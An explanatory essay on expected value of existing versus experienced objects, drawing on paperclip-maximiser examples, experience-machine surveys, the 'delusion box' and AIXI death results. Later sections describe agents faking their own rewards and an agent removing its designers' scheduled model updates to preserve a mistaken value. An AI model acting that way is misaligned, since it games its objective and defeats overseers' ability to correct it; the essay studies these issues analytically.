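# Expected value of what exists and of what is experienced: how the two lead to different choices

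## Paperclips that exist and paperclips that are experienced

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Its standard tool is expected value, an average over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that cares about some kind of object might average the number of objects that exist or the number it experiences. In most ordinary choices, the two averages rise and fall together. They differ when objects exist that the agent never perceives. The clearest example is an option that kills the agent, or permanently shuts it down, before any of the objects appear. An agent that counts existing objects can have good reason to take that option, while one that counts only the objects it experiences has none, even if the two agree on every fact and probability.

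### Expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is, and the probabilities of all the outcomes of one option add up to 1. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, an option that yields 10 paperclips with probability 0.3 and 2 paperclips with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Neither outcome contains 4.4 paperclips, but the figure allows the option to be ranked against others. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser.

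One argument for ranking options by their average value comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Expected utility*, on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and decision-making, mentions this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers rivals to expected utility theory but still calls it the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing well given one's aims. The entry also lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

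The numbers in a utility function have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and then adding a constant b changes each option's expected utility from E to aE + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves the order of the options unchanged. With a = 3 and b = 10, the option above goes from 4.4 to 23.2, and a rival worth 4 goes to 22. But the order can change if the constant is added only to the outcomes in which the agent is still alive. Once the other outcomes have their utilities, the number assigned to the agent's death can therefore affect which option ranks higher.

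### Two sums

Paperclips are the usual example because of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent with one simple goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to result in the most paperclips. In the fuller version, its utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Under this version, four paperclips that last thirteen days (52 paperclip-days) beat five that last ten (50). If all the paperclips in a problem last equally long, though, a plain count gives the same choices, because duration multiplies every outcome by the same positive number.

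There is no observer anywhere in this definition. The agent's own survival has value to it only as a means, because a working agent can usually go on to make more paperclips. Where its destruction would lead to more of them, it prefers its destruction. An agent of this kind is an object-counting agent, and the quantity it maximises is existing value:

existing value = Σ_w p(w) × N(w)

Here w runs over the possible outcomes of an option, p(w) is the probability of outcome w under that option, and N(w) is the number of paperclips in w. The sign Σ means "add up over".

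An experience-counting agent maximises experienced value:

experienced value = Σ_w p(w) × Σ_i m(i) × n(i,w)

The inner sum runs over experiencers i, where n(i,w) is the number of paperclips that i experiences in outcome w, and m(i) is the weight given to i's experiences. If an outcome contains five paperclips, and one observer sees all five while another sees three, then N is 5 and, with both observers at weight 1, the inner sum is 8. If the same five paperclips are locked in a box that nobody opens, N is still 5 but the inner sum is 0. In the simplest case, the agent counts only its own experiences, with weight 1, and the inner sum has a single term.

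The two sums can favor different choices only if the share of paperclips that the agent experiences varies from one outcome to another. If a lone agent sees exactly half the paperclips in every outcome, its experienced value is half the existing value for every option. It therefore ranks the options in the same order as an agent that counts all the paperclips that exist. Removal, meaning the agent's death, deletion or permanent shutdown as a result of an option, changes the share as much as possible, because the share is zero from then on.

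### Five paperclips against four

The distinction came up on LessWrong in February 2014, in an argument between two pseudonymous users, yttrium and Manfred (*All of yttrium's Comments + Replies*). On 11 February, yttrium had proposed that the probability of being a given mind should grow with the amount of matter that computes it. Manfred answered with a bet. Humans toss a coin to decide whether a paperclip maximiser will run on a 1 kg computer or a 2 kg computer. The program performs the same computation on either, so the agent cannot tell which one it is on. Before telling it which, Manfred offers it two options. Option A makes 5 paperclips if the agent is on the 1 kg machine and none otherwise. Option B makes 4 if it is on the 2 kg machine and none otherwise.

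The existing value of A is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, and that of B is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. A is higher, and Manfred concluded that the paperclip-maximising strategy gives the two machines equal weight. The case is a fairly sensitive test of that conclusion. Let x be the agent's credence, or probability, that it is on the 1 kg machine. A is then worth 5x and B is worth 4(1 − x), so A is better only when x is above 4/9. An agent that weighted the machines by mass would lean towards the heavier one, and leaning a little is enough to make it switch to B.

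In reply, yttrium changed the set-up so that both computers run at the same time. The experimenters make 5 paperclips if the 1 kg machine chooses A, and 4 if the 2 kg machine chooses B. Neither machine can tell which it is, and since they run the same program on the same information, they choose alike. Both picking A yields 5 paperclips and both picking B yields 4, so an object-counting agent still picks A. But yttrium held that the machines should pick B if they care about experienced paperclips and each learns only of those its own choice produces.

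Under the second formula, A is worth 5 × m(1 kg) and B is worth 4 × m(2 kg), so B wins only if m(2 kg) is more than 1.25 times m(1 kg). If the two values of m are equal, the experience-counting machines pick A like everyone else. Anyone who doubted the weighting by mass had no reason to accept yttrium's answer. Manfred replied that he had put the computers in separate possible worlds so that neither would get utility from paperclips the other had made.

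In yttrium's next case, which does not depend on mass, option A kills the maximiser before any paperclip exists. According to yttrium, the paperclip maximiser would still choose A, but a maximiser of experienced paperclips would choose B. The comment does not include the calculations, but they are short. We assume that some automatic process makes the five paperclips after the agent's death, that under B the agent lives to see all four of its paperclips, and that only the agent's own experiences count, with weight 1.

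| Option | Existing value | Experienced value |
|---|---|---|
| A, agent survives and sees the paperclips | ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 |
| A, agent dies first | ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |
| B | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |

The agent's death doesn't change the left-hand column, but it reduces A's entry in the right-hand column to 0. That entry would stay at 0 however productive A was. If A led to five million paperclips, its existing value would be 2.5 million, but its experienced value would still be 0, compared with 2 for the other option.

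The timing of the agent's death matters. If the agent lived long enough to see k of A's five paperclips, A's experienced value would be k/2, which equals B's at four paperclips and exceeds it only at five. If A instead killed the agent with probability d before any paperclips were made, whichever machine the agent is on, and otherwise let it see every paperclip, A's experienced value would be 2.5 × (1 − d). This is below B's value of 2 when d is greater than 0.2, so with these payoffs the two agents would then choose differently.

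None of the four challenges to expected utility theory removes the disagreement in the fatal case. For the object-counting agent, A is an even chance of five paperclips or none, and B is an even chance of four or none. Anyone who prefers more paperclips to fewer takes A, however averse to risk. For the experience-counting agent, A is a certainty of nothing and B is an even chance of four, so it takes B. The agents agree about the coin but count different things. As yttrium put it, the probability of experiencing paperclips differs from the probability of their existing, and under the fatal A these are 0 and ½. Starting from that difference, Manfred next objected that we learn little about experience from a robot that maximises some measure of it, since anything can go into a utility function.

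### What the formulas leave open

The calculations don't show which sum an agent should maximize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. By that standard, the agent that dies for 2.5 expected paperclips and the agent that lives for 2 are both rational, so the choice of what to count has to be justified on other grounds.

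It also matters whose experiences are counted. Suppose a bystander sees any paperclips that appear under either option, and the bystander's experiences have weight b against the agent's 1. The fatal A is then worth ½ × 5b = 2.5b, and B is worth ½ × (4 + 4b) = 2 + 2b, because both people see its four paperclips. B stays ahead unless b is more than 4. For any ordinary weight, then, counting existing paperclips and counting experienced ones still favor different options, because the bystander sees B's paperclips as well as A's.

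The table contains a zero because a dead agent experiences no paperclips and the calculation includes outcomes that the agent does not survive. Zero is low compared with four paperclips, but it would be high for an agent whose other outcomes had negative values. One could instead drop the outcomes that the agent does not survive and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, but the fatal version of A would then have no outcomes left.

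The weights m(i) raise a different difficulty, which is how to count instances. In yttrium's version with two computers, two instances of one program have the same information and so make the same choice. Another commenter in the thread imagined a machine built to maximise pleasure in systems sufficiently similar to itself, and noted that everything then depends on when it counts two such systems and when only one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in the same state have two experiences, rather than one experience with a spare physical basis. Bostrom adds that for some unreliable or partly parallel computers, the number of identical experiences need not be whole. If that is right, m(i) could be a fraction. Whether a computer's size matters is even more contentious. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* considers a computer twice as thick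 as another that runs the same program, and denies that the thicker one has more experience.

Even someone with a settled view on all of this would have to decide where in the formula a weight belongs. Each term of experienced value is a product, p(w) × m(i) × n(i,w), so doubling p(w) has the same effect on that term as doubling m(i). An agent that thinks the 2 kg machine should count double can therefore put the factor of 2 in either its probabilities or its weights. If it does both, the heavier machine counts four times as much.

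## Choosing whether to count objects or experiences

An agent must decide what to count before it can weight anything. The number of paperclips that exist can differ from the number experienced, even if the agent survives whichever option it chooses. Some paperclips may be where nobody looks, like those in the locked box, or somebody may see paperclips that aren't there.

### Hidden paperclips and illusory ones

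Suppose an agent has an hour to spend. It can run a machine that makes 10 paperclips and permanently seals them in a vault. It can make 3 paperclips by hand at its desk. Or it can put on a headset that shows it 20 convincing simulated paperclips.

| Option | Paperclips that exist | Paperclips the agent seems to see | Paperclips that exist and that the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 10 | 0 | 0 |
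| Desk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Headset | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The best choice is different in each column. The object-counting agent fills the vault, and an agent that counts whatever it seems to see puts on the headset. An agent that counts a paperclip only if it is both real and seen stays at the desk. "Experienced" could mean either of the last two columns, so a description of an experience-counting agent needs to specify whether illusions count. On the plainest reading they do, because a perfect illusion feels the same as the real thing.

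Uncertainty can change the experience-counting agent's choice. That agent prefers the vault to the desk if there is a greater than 0.3 chance that somebody will open the vault and show the agent its contents, and it prefers the headset to the desk if the headset works with a probability above 0.15. Neither probability affects how many paperclips exist, so the object-counting agent's choice stays the same.

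### Whose experience counts

In the examples so far, only the agent saw the paperclips. Suppose it must now choose between keeping 4 paperclips at home and sending 3 to a museum, where ten visitors will each see all three and the agent will see none. An agent that counts only its own experiences compares 4 with 0 and keeps the paperclips at home. An agent that counts everyone's experiences equally compares 4 with 30 and sends 3 to the museum. An agent that counts objects compares 4 with 3, so it makes the same choice as the agent that counts only its own experiences.

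An agent could also count only its copies' experiences. It would then send the paperclips only if enough of the visitors were copies, and it would need a rule for how to count a paperclip that several copies see. The agent that counts anyone's experience would value the museum at 30 even if it did not survive the delivery. Like an object-counting agent, it can therefore accept its own removal, but only if someone is left to see the paperclips.

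### The predicted future and the predicted mind

De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals that a mind receives from the world. A function that measures pleasure minus pain is perception-determined, but one that counts living humans is not.

The post answers an argument that everyone's utility function must be perception-determined. According to this argument, the outside world can affect a person's decisions only through their state of mind, so the utility function must take states of mind as its inputs. People choosing between options can then only be comparing the experiences they expect to have. On this view, someone who would die to save others must expect a burst of satisfaction just before death that outweighs the rest of their life.

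De Blanc doubted that a few moments could hold that much satisfaction, though he admitted that he had no good reference for this. His main objection is to the structure of the calculation. To evaluate a plan, an agent predicts several possible futures, including its own later mind in each. These predictions are all in the agent's present mind, as the argument requires, but the agent can base its utilities on any part of them, not only the part about its later mind. In the vault example, the agent predicts that there will be ten paperclips and that its later self will see none of them. It can assign a utility of 10 based on the first prediction or 0 based on the second, and its preferences will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms either way.

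One commenter objected that an agent has only sense data and must reconstruct the world from them before it can apply a utility function to the world, so any utility function it can compute is really a function of perceptions. Agents do get their information this way, but that doesn't mean they must value their future perceptions. The agent can estimate what is in the vault from what it has already perceived, such as the machine running and the door closing, without seeing the paperclips later. If "perceptions" also include the agent's memory of its own actions, a function of perceptions can distinguish a real desk from a headset that the agent remembers putting on, and the disagreement is then almost entirely about what the word "perceptions" covers.

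De Blanc argues that an agent may count objects, but the argument gives no reason to do so. People usually look for a reason in examples, and another commenter on the post gave a good one. Your best friend is dying. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered and moved far away, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumed that people would choose A, even though they would then have a living friend and no experience of him.

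One reply was that a hallucination indistinguishable from the friend might be as conscious as he was, in which case Pill B replaces him with another conscious being. A defender of the perceptual view had also already suggested that people who say they would die for others enjoy seeing themselves that way as they say it, and the same could be said of anyone who picks Pill A. But if a passing feeling at the moment of choice can explain any choice, then no choice could count against the perceptual view, which makes the view less informative than it looks.

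### The experience machine

The best-known example is Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version. The machine can give a person any experience, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. Users enter for life and forget having entered. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. If they refuse a life that would feel better, they seem to care about something besides how life feels.

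His target was hedonism about well-being, a respectable position in the tradition of Bentham and Hume, which holds that only the pleasure and pain we feel affect how well our lives go. Hedonists accept that events in the world matter. They say that winning a Nobel Prize, for example, improves a life because of the pleasure it brings. But they deny that an event could be good or bad for someone whose experience it never affects, and many people find it hard to say what such a benefit would consist in.

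This is a claim about what is good for one person, so it doesn't follow that a hedonist should enter the machine regardless of the effect on others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hedonistic utilitarians, who count everyone's pleasure. They would do better to stay outside as long as they could persuade two or more others to plug in, because two blissful lives add more pleasure than one.

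Most people value reality, but that does not prove that reality is valuable. Defenders of Nozick can argue more strongly that reality's value best explains why so many people refuse the experience machine, though hedonists have offered other explanations. Matthew Silverstein traced the refusal itself to pleasure, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires. The refusals look like a counterexample to the theory of motivation this requires. There is more evidence for status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) cites experiments in which researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then offered a free swap. Only about 10% swapped, when about half would be expected to.

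Weijers reversed Nozick's story to test for the same bias. In this version, you learn that you have been in a machine all along. You visit reality and find it a little duller than your usual life, with most of your friends and family missing. You can stay in reality, or return to the machine and forget the visit. In his experience of presenting both stories, far more people chose the machine in this one. If people simply valued reality above pleasure, where they started should not matter much.

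### What people chose in surveys

Felipe De Brigard ran the first well-known surveys of this type in 2010. He asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine, and varied the real life waiting outside. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, and gave each student one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's. Another was about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Students given this scenario said which life would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, a revised story in which Boris will be equally happy either way.

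| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for a real life in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for a real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine, or stay in reality | 16% |
| Weijers | Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 10% |

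The contrast between the first and third rows is the usual evidence for status quo bias, but it is weaker than it looks. In the first case, people who left De Brigard's machine would go to prison, which gave them a reason to stay unrelated to habit. The group was also small, with only 24 students, of whom 21 chose to stay. De Brigard didn't test Nozick's own version on his students, so differences between the two samples may account for part of the gap.

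Two earlier surveys by Weijers, from 2011, come closer to isolating the bias. When a stranger living in reality was offered a place in the machine, 45 of 93 students (48%) said he should accept. When he had already spent half his life inside, 75 of 124 (60%) said he should choose the machine. The difference of 12 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The bias may well be real, but it is modest on this evidence.

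Rowland gives the number of respondents behind the 54.5% as 82, but a note by Weijers gives 77, which fits better because 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 is. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split.

Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. Suppose a life is worth its pleasure plus a bonus r if it is real. When a real life and a machine life are equally pleasant, anyone with r above zero chooses the real one, as 73 of 81 people did. When the machine life is far more pleasant, people choose the real one only if r is larger than the difference in pleasure, and about half chose it. De Brigard's figures also fit this model, because support for the machine fell as the real life on offer improved.

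The objection to the 10% result is that respondents could choose reality without giving up any pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should then choose reality. Even someone 99% sure that only pleasure counts would do so. The survey therefore shows that r is above zero for most people, but r could be tiny. The survey also didn't offer "equally good" as an answer. Rowland replied that respondents had explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

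Other surveys changed how the machine affected a person's contact with the world. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced it with a pill that makes life more pleasant but leaves perception of the world intact, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is also more familiar than a machine, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the absence of illusions. Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that people stay where they are to keep their relationships, which would be a reasonable preference rather than a bias. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, designed a survey around that possibility, varying the relationships available in each scenario. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still gives status quo bias and risk aversion as possible explanations for the refusals.

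All of these surveys test the headset case, whether people will accept pleasant illusions. They tell us little about the vault case, whether people value good things that they never perceive. Weijers observes, only informally, that people without philosophical training answer confidently when asked in general whether an event they never experience, even indirectly, can make their lives go worse. Their answers often contradict what they say about a particular case, such as an insult behind their backs that never has any effect on them. The surveys make it unlikely that most people are pure experience-counting agents, but they don't support the idea that people are pure object-counting agents.

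### The delusion box

A formal version of the headset appears in work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents of this type a "delusion box". Everything the environment sends to the agent first passes through the box, which runs a program the agent writes, so the agent can make itself observe anything it likes. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ in what they try to maximize, and argued that three of them would use the box.

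The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its credence that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if we assume a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will switch to using it by the time its credence passes two-thirds, and exploration can raise its credence above that.

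A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. If three faked observations would meet the condition and the real job takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once P is above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce predictable observations. Both agents stop observing the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward.

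The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently, because it can't learn about the world beyond the box from the output of its own program. Its utility still depends on what it observes, so that dependence can't fully explain self-deception. The problem arises when an agent can write high-scoring observations for itself, as an agent that counts the paperclips it seems to see can.

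### Utility on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy much like de Blanc's view of human choice. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He values their happiness without needing to see it. Watching a film doesn't change his opinion of the world, because he knows it's a film.

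In Hibbard's notation, h is the history of actions and observations, q is the model that best explains it, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The agent assigns a utility to each possible state of affairs and averages these utilities, weighted by the probability its model gives each state. Suppose the agent has sealed its vault, and its model gives a probability of 0.9 to ten paperclips inside and 0.1 to none. Its expected utility is 9, though it sees no paperclips. If it puts on the headset, h includes that action, so an accurate model gives nearly all the probability to states with no paperclips, and the twenty it sees add almost nothing to its expected utility. This works only if h includes the agent's actions. The rewards and goals of Ring and Orseau's first two agents depend on observations alone.

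In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proves for one small example that the agent leaves its delusion box off. The environment has three hidden on/off variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The delusion box lets it replace its observations with values of its own. The agent guesses correctly 99% of the time with the box off, but only 50% of the time with it on.

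Hibbard argues that such agents in general won't deceive themselves, because they need accurate estimates and so keep observing. This reason is less general than the example suggests, because the agent in the example gets utility for guessing correctly. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips gains nothing merely from being surer of that number. Blindness hurts it only if observing would have helped it make or protect more paperclips. Observing usually will help, but an agent with nothing left to do would have no reason to use or avoid the box. Hibbard concedes a similar point about a fully deterministic world, where an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything without observing, but he replies that our universe isn't like that.

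Other problems arise even if the agent doesn't deceive itself. Its designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what to look for. The description may match several things in the finished model, or nothing. Even "paperclip" may have no corresponding category. For this reason, Hibbard says that the method won't work in arbitrary environments, and that his paper argues from examples without a general proof. The model can also be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that inaccurate models cause failures much simpler than self-deception, and imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

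An agent may also resist corrections to its model. Suppose its current model classifies staples as paperclips, and its designers have arranged for regular updates that will eventually fix this. Judged by the current model, the updates would make the agent neglect objects that count as paperclips, so it has a reason to remove the updates from its program. Hibbard had shown that, under some common assumptions, an agent won't choose to change its utility function. That stability keeps the agent from giving itself an easier utility function, but here it also protects the mistake. Hibbard's first solution is to divide the work between two agents, one that learns the model without acting in the world and another that uses the model to act.

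## Valuing outcomes from which the agent has been removed

Hibbard's agent computes utility from a model of the world, and a good model can describe times when the agent no longer exists. An agent that computes utility from its own experiences can predict its death just as well. Both need a value for outcomes that they won't live through. There are several ways to calculate that value, and they can give very different values for the same option.

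### Three ways to score a fatal option

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option, S, and a risky one, R. Under S it survives and sees 6 paperclips. Under R it has a 0.4 chance of surviving and seeing 10 paperclips. Otherwise it dies, and an automatic process then makes 20 paperclips that nobody sees.

An object-counting agent includes those 20 paperclips, so it values R at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. An experience-counting agent can use the zero rule, which keeps the fatal outcome in the sum but adds nothing for the time after the agent's death. R is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The survival-conditional rule drops the fatal outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. That leaves only the outcome with 10 paperclips, so R is worth 10.

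Now take a third option, R′, which is the same as R except that the process makes nothing after the agent's death.

| Treatment | S | R | R′ | Choice between R and S | Choice between R′ and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all objects | 6 | 16 | 4 | R | S |
| Zero rule | 6 | 4 | 4 | S | S |
| Survival-conditional rule | 6 | 10 | 10 | R | R′ |

An agent that chooses R over S might be counting all objects or ignoring its own death. If it then turns down R′, it was counting objects, because R′ differs from R only in what exists after the agent is gone. An agent that turns down both is following the zero rule. Turning down R but accepting R′ fits none of the three treatments, because the agent would have to prefer dying in an empty world to dying in one with 20 paperclips.

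R′ can be used to distinguish the treatments only if the chance of survival is below 0.6. If it were 0.7, R′ would be worth 7 both to an agent that counts objects and to one that follows the zero rule, so both would accept it, as would an agent that ignores its death.

The treatments also differ in the value, d, that they give to the fatal outcome of R′. R′ is worth 4 + 0.6d, which is more than 6 whenever d is above 3⅓. The zero rule sets d at 0. A count of objects does too, because no paperclips exist in that outcome. The survival-conditional rule values R′ at 10, which is equivalent to setting d at 10. If the agent would see 50 paperclips by surviving, d would be 50. This rule therefore gives death whatever value the option has, on average, for an agent that survives it, so the value of death varies from one option to another.

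### Death partway through

Suppose a machine makes 5 paperclips, one a day, and the agent dies after seeing 3 of them. The existing value is 5 and the experienced value is 3, because the zero rule applies only to what comes after the agent's death. Scoring the whole outcome as 0 because the agent dies in it would be a mistake. It would rank this outcome below one in which the agent lives and sees only one paperclip, and it would make every human life worth 0, since everyone dies eventually.

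If duration matters, the agent misses more by dying early. In Yudkowsky's fuller definition, a paperclip counts for as long as it lasts. If all 5 paperclips appear together and last ten days, and the agent sees 3 of them for two days before it dies, the world contains 50 paperclip-days and the agent experiences 6. It misses 20 paperclip-days from the 2 paperclips it never saw and 24 from the 3 it saw.

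Versions of the survival-conditional rule differ in how they handle deaths at different times. One drops every outcome in which the agent ever dies. Another goes through the future step by step and, at each step, rescales the probabilities of the outcomes the agent survives so that they sum to one. If an agent has a 99% chance of surviving each year, without end, its chance of surviving forever is zero, so the first version has nothing left to average. The second still gives an answer, because the agent always has some chance of surviving the next year.

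### Survival as a means

The object-counting agent chose R partly because the example left out the paperclips it could make later. Suppose it will make M more if it survives. S is then worth 6 + M to it, and R is worth 0.4 × (10 + M) + 0.6 × 20, or 16 + 0.4M. R is better only if M is below 16⅔. An agent that makes one paperclip a day and expects to run for another month should therefore choose S.

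An object-counting agent accepts an option that is certain to kill it only if its death leads to more paperclips than the agent and others would have made if it had lived.

If a replacement would make M′ paperclips after the agent's death, the expected value of R rises by 0.6M′, and R is better whenever M − M′ is below 16⅔. If the replacement is equally productive, that difference is zero, so the agent goes back to choosing R, however large M is. An experience-counting agent gives no value to the replacement's paperclips. It values S at 6 + M and R at 4 + 0.4M, so it chooses S for every M.

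An agent's efforts to stay alive are poor evidence of whether it values the paperclips that exist or only those it sees, because both kinds of agent will normally avoid danger, one to make more paperclips and the other to see more. We would learn more by offering to replace the agent with one that is better at making paperclips.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, follows the zero rule even though no part of its definition mentions death. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It predicts the next percept by averaging the predictions of all the programs that might be producing its percepts. Some of these programs compute forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them. AIXI has to keep them in the average, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to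 less than 1. A set of probabilities that can fall short in this way is called a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action just taken, e runs over the possible percepts, and ν gives the probability of each. If an agent assigns probability 0.5 to seeing a paperclip next and 0.3 to seeing none, the loss is 0.2.

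*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed interpreting this loss as the agent's probability of dying. AIXI is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The definition covers any pattern of risk over time, because every sequence of death probabilities has a semimeasure with matching losses.

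One could also model death as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, receiving the same reward at every later step. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models give every plan the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. They add a "death percept" whose probability equals the missing probability, so that the total is 1. Each term this adds to the expected value is a probability multiplied by a reward of 0, so the sum doesn't change. An agent that leaves death out of its model therefore behaves as if it had included death and given it a value of zero.

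### Why the zero point matters

Valuing death at zero causes no problem when other rewards are positive. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative and at least one action is worth more than zero, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available, because zero is then the best value it can get. Changing the reward range from 0 to 1 to a range from −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

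The result about positive rewards covers only certain and immediate death, so such an agent may still take risks. In the first example, a zero-rule agent would choose R′ over S if R′ yielded 16 paperclips when the agent survived, because the expected value of R′ would then be 0.4 × 16 = 6.4.

Rewards from 0 to 1 and rewards from −1 to 0 differ only by a constant, which would not change the agent's preferences if it were added to every outcome. But an agent that receives no percept receives no reward, so the constant is not added to the fatal outcomes. If we subtract 8 from each outcome that the agent survives, S falls from 6 to −2, while R′ falls from 4 to 0.4 × (10 − 8) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so R′ is now better. The order changes once the constant subtracted is larger than 3⅓, which is the value of d at which the agent was indifferent between R′ and S.

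Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes a plan's expected value by c times the expected number of steps the agent survives, with later steps counting for less if the agent discounts the future. A positive c therefore favors longer survival, and a negative c favors shorter survival. The constant doesn't change the ranking of plans if they all give the same chances of survival. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the ranking, because it leaves zero unchanged.

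We can fix this by including the death state explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. If we also subtract 8 from the fatal outcome, R′ is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−8) = −4. S is worth −2, so it is ahead by 2, as it was at the start.

Someone still has to choose the death reward. For an agent that counts the paperclips it experiences, zero is the natural choice, because a dead agent sees no paperclips, just like a living agent in an empty room. Its count can't be negative, so it never has a reason to seek death. With the same death reward, an agent that counts the paperclips it sees minus the staples it sees would prefer death to a life in which it saw more staples than paperclips.

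Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might stop an agent from becoming dangerously capable, because the agent would try to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They concede that an agent trying to destroy itself is a hazard too, and that giving it a safe way to do this would be hard. They also warn that their results concern agents that no computer can run, and that real agents may behave differently.

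### Survivors become confident

AIXI has to use experience to estimate its chance of dying, but it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe version of it, in which percepts keep their relative probabilities but never stop arriving. Survival is more probable in the safe world, so each time the agent survives a risk, the ratio of its credence in the risky world to its credence in the safe one falls, and no experience could raise it again.

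If the risk is 10% at every step and the agent starts with equal credence in the two worlds, the ratio of its credence in the risky world to its credence in the other is 0.9ⁿ after n steps. Its credence in the risky world is about 26% after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the sequence of actions it actually takes, goes to zero in the long run, even if the real risk stays the same.

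This is ordinary and correct updating for an agent with those starting credences. If 1,000 such agents started in each world, all 1,000 in the safe world would be alive after 50 steps, compared with about five in the risky one. Nearly all the survivors would be right to believe they were in the safe world, but the five in the risky world would be equally confident and still face a 10% risk at the next step.

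As AIXI survives, its predictions approach those of the safe twin, which are the true probabilities rescaled to leave out death. A long-lived agent that follows the zero rule still gives death a value of zero, but it no longer expects to die, so it may choose as though it followed the survival-conditional rule.

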